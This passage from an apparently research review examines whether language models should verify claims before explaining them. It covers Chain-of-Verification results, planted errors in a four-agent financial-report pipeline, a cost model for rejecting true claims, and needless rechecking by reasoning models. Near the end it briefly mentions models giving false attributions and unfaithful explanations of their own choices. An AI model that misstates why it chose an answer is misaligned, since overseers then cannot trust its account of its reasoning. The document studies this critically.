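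Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Checking is easier because the question supplies the person, while writing a list requires the model to think of people who fit. The method would help less if checking a claim were as hard as producing it.

The wording of the checking question also mattered. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were right when the factored version used open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% when it used yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

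In biographies, the share of facts supported by evidence rose from 55.9% in the draft to 60.8% with the joint version and 63.7% with the factored version. Adding a separate step to compare each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. The biographies also shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these figures suggests that unsupported facts fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

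Part of these gains could come from the extra computation rather than the checking. A fairer comparison would let the model use the same number of tokens to write several drafts and keep the claims the drafts have in common.

Wu and Yao's results also suggest that a checker should see as little of the earlier work as possible. When they repeated their method over several rounds, they passed on only the latest answer each time. This worked much better on MATH500 than a method that also passed on the earlier reasoning. That method got worse as the history grew.

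Chain-of-Verification checks stated facts, and Dhuliawala and colleagues say they did not address mistakes in reasoning. This is an important gap for explanations. The method could check both parts of "the company's costs rose because fuel became more expensive", but both can be true even if fuel had nothing to do with the rise in costs.

### When the checker lacks the same fact

Later researchers have built on the method either by training models to check themselves or by giving them outside evidence. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on examples in which it answers a question, writes and answers a checking question, answers the original question again, and judges whether its answers are consistent. The training leaves out some of the wrong answers so the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. The researchers applied this only to short factual questions.

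Checking whether a model's answers are consistent can't expose an error that it makes every time. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it relies only on the model's own knowledge. Sadi and colleagues' experiment suggests this could be common with obscure facts, since asking again in a fresh conversation almost never produced the right answer.

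*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found little benefit from the method in chemistry. Four models used it without outside tools, three times for each question. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, while errors about the symmetry of crystals rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. Errors about the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, after the researchers corrected for a minus sign that their grading program misread. A model that has stored the wrong formula will probably give it again when it answers a checking question.

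Outside evidence can break this circle, but only if it exists and the checker finds it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search for documents, describes a common design that drafts an answer, extracts its claims, looks for evidence on each one, and revises the draft. By the survey's estimate, this roughly doubles the time needed to produce an answer. The survey also describes a failure in which a system attaches irrelevant evidence to a claim because the format requires a citation, so readers can see a false claim with a source beside it.

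### Early and late checks

Chain-of-Verification checks claims after the model has written a whole draft. Checking each claim before more text builds on it might work better. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in a chain of four AI agents that write financial reports. A Researcher copies figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into prose, and a Reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Each agent sees only what the previous one wrote.

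In one example, the Researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and the Writer attributes this rise, which did not happen, to supply chain disruptions.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's figures, usually by raising or lowering an amount by 15 to 40%. After each stage, they asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims without giving it access to the filings. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the raw figures, 60.4% after the Analyst's work, 53.2% after the Writer's and 50.9% in the final report.

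This suggests that errors become harder to spot as other text builds on them. But these percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that were no longer in the text. In a later experiment, where a different model wrote the reports, more than a third of the planted errors were missing from the final reports even without any checking. If something similar happened here, part of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% reflects errors that were no longer there to catch.

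GPT-4o could judge only whether a figure looked plausible. Other models under the same conditions caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the raw errors and did better on percentages than on dollar amounts. A change of a few billion dollars can look normal for a company as large as Boeing.

The later experiment directly compared early and late checks. A simple program checked figures in the text against the correct values, either after each of the first three agents or only at the end.

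| | No check | Check at the end | Checks between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors in the final report** | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| **Reports free of planted errors** | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| **Quality score (1 to 5)** | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the early checks passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check ran after the last agent had finished, so it could not correct anything. The difference between 16.2% and 58.4% therefore reflects both checking early and being able to fix the errors found. A fair test of timing would let the final check send its corrections to an agent that rewrites the report.

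Errors became harder to catch once they were part of a narrative, but much less so than the researchers suggest. The last of the three early checks found only 10.7% of errors, which they take as evidence that errors in a narrative are nearly impossible to catch. But this is again a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% were still present when that check ran, so it caught about 43% of those that remained (10.7 / 24.6). By the same calculation, the check after the Analyst caught about 74%.

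The early checks rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions, because the program had the correct values to compare against. People who already have those values have less need for a model to supply them. Even so, in 87 of the 266 cases, a later agent dropped the wrong figure without using the correct one, leaving a gap in the report.

Singh and Pawar think such gaps explain the lower quality score, which measures consistency rather than truth. Some of the drop may also be chance, because the reports checked at the end scored 0.28 points higher than the unchecked ones even though that check changed nothing.

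### The cost of rejecting true claims

A check's usefulness depends on how many true claims it rejects as well as how many false ones it catches. Singh and Pawar don't report how often GPT-4o, the judge that had no correct values to consult, rejected true claims.

Suppose a model is about to explain 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. An early check that catches 72.0% of the false claims would miss 56, and a late check that catches 50.9% would miss about 98. Suppose also that each check wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims.

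| | No check | Early check | Late check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted** | 200 | 56 | 98 |
| **True claims accepted** | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| **True claims rejected** | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| **Share of accepted claims that are false** | 20% | 7.2% | 12.0% |

The early check prevents 144 false explanations at the cost of 80 true ones. In general, let *p* be the share of claims that are false, *d* the share of false claims that the check catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it rejects. If explaining a false claim does harm *H* and withholding a true explanation does harm *R*, the check is worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of running it, when

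*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

With the early check's figures, this is true whenever *H* is more than about 0.56 times *R*. The balance changes if false claims are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same check would catch about 14 of them and reject 98 true ones, which is about seven true claims rejected for every false one caught.

The early check might also reject more true claims, because a judge could be more suspicious of a bare figure than of the same figure in a well-written paragraph. If the early check rejected 20% of true claims and the late check rejected 10%, checking early would catch 42 more false claims but reject 80 more true ones. Catching more errors alone therefore doesn't show that the early judge is better at telling true claims from false ones.

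Some systems deliberately accept a serious drawback of this kind. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checker in which a language model judges a claim against passages of evidence, and a program then applies rules to the judgment. A verdict of "supported" stands only if the model rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of at least 0.6, and also judged that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". These rules catch verdicts that the model's own assessment doesn't justify, but not errors that arise when the model misreads a passage with high confidence.

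A check can also favour keeping the original answer. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) had GPT-4.1 review its own exam answers and told it to change only those that were clearly wrong. Shin considers this instruction crucial for preventing needless corrections. With this check, the average score of the best version of the model, which Shin had trained on past exams, rose from 92.3 to 94.7 out of 175. The pass mark was 93.

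A version trained on separate true-or-false statements improved much more, from 64.0 to 80.7. The exam requires a strict answer format, so some of that gain may come from fixing formatting rather than legal errors. The reviewer also saw the earlier answer, and Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that this is a disadvantage.

### Needless rechecking

Reasoning models often check their own work, and most of these checks change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify each step four models took in solving mathematics problems. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and about 85 to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

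One system compares each new recheck with similar past ones and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so many of the model's checks had been unnecessary.

However, if a model can't tell in advance which checks will find a mistake, making ten checks to correct one mistake may be reasonable. These models were also checking mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about how often a model should recheck a remembered fact.

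### From a correct verdict to a good explanation

A claim that passes a check can still be explained badly. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) tested a system that writes fact-checking articles, first with a plain prompt and then with one that supplied the verdict. The second prompt resembles the explanation step of verify-then-explain, because the model did not have to decide whether the claim was true.

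When the model had the verdict, the precision of its articles' citations rose from 0.051 to 0.210 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of relevant evidence they cited rose from 0.138 to 0.304. The score for how well their reasoning matched articles by professional fact-checkers hardly changed, from 0.298 to 0.311. Having the verdict therefore helped the model find evidence to cite much more than it helped it explain why the verdict was right.

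The same limit applies more strongly to self-explanations. With verify-then-explain, a program can check the conversation to confirm that a model chose answer B before the model explains the choice. That would catch false attributions like those in Wu's experiment on swapped preferences. But it wouldn't reveal why the model chose B, so the explanation could still be unfaithful.

### The missing comparison

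None of these experiments tested a model on the same true and false claims in all four orders and then examined the explanations. Devasier compared verdicts given before reasons with verdicts given after them, but had no separate check. Dhuliawala and colleagues separated the check from the draft, but tested lists, short answers and biographies. Singh and Pawar studied reports that contained explanations, but they counted wrong figures rather than wrong reasons, and only the early checks could lead to corrections.

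A direct comparison would use claims that people might ask a model to explain, including some the model can recognise as false and some it can't. Every group of trials would give the model the same evidence and the same number of tokens. One group would run the separate check but ignore its result, to show whether any benefit comes from the check itself or from the extra computation. Another could have the model argue against the claim first, much as people do in counter-explanation.

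Researchers would count how many false claims the model explained, how many new false statements each explanation added, and how many true claims the model refused to explain. They could then run the same check after the explanation instead of before it, with the same ability to correct or withdraw the text. If checking first still left fewer errors, the difference would be due to the order.
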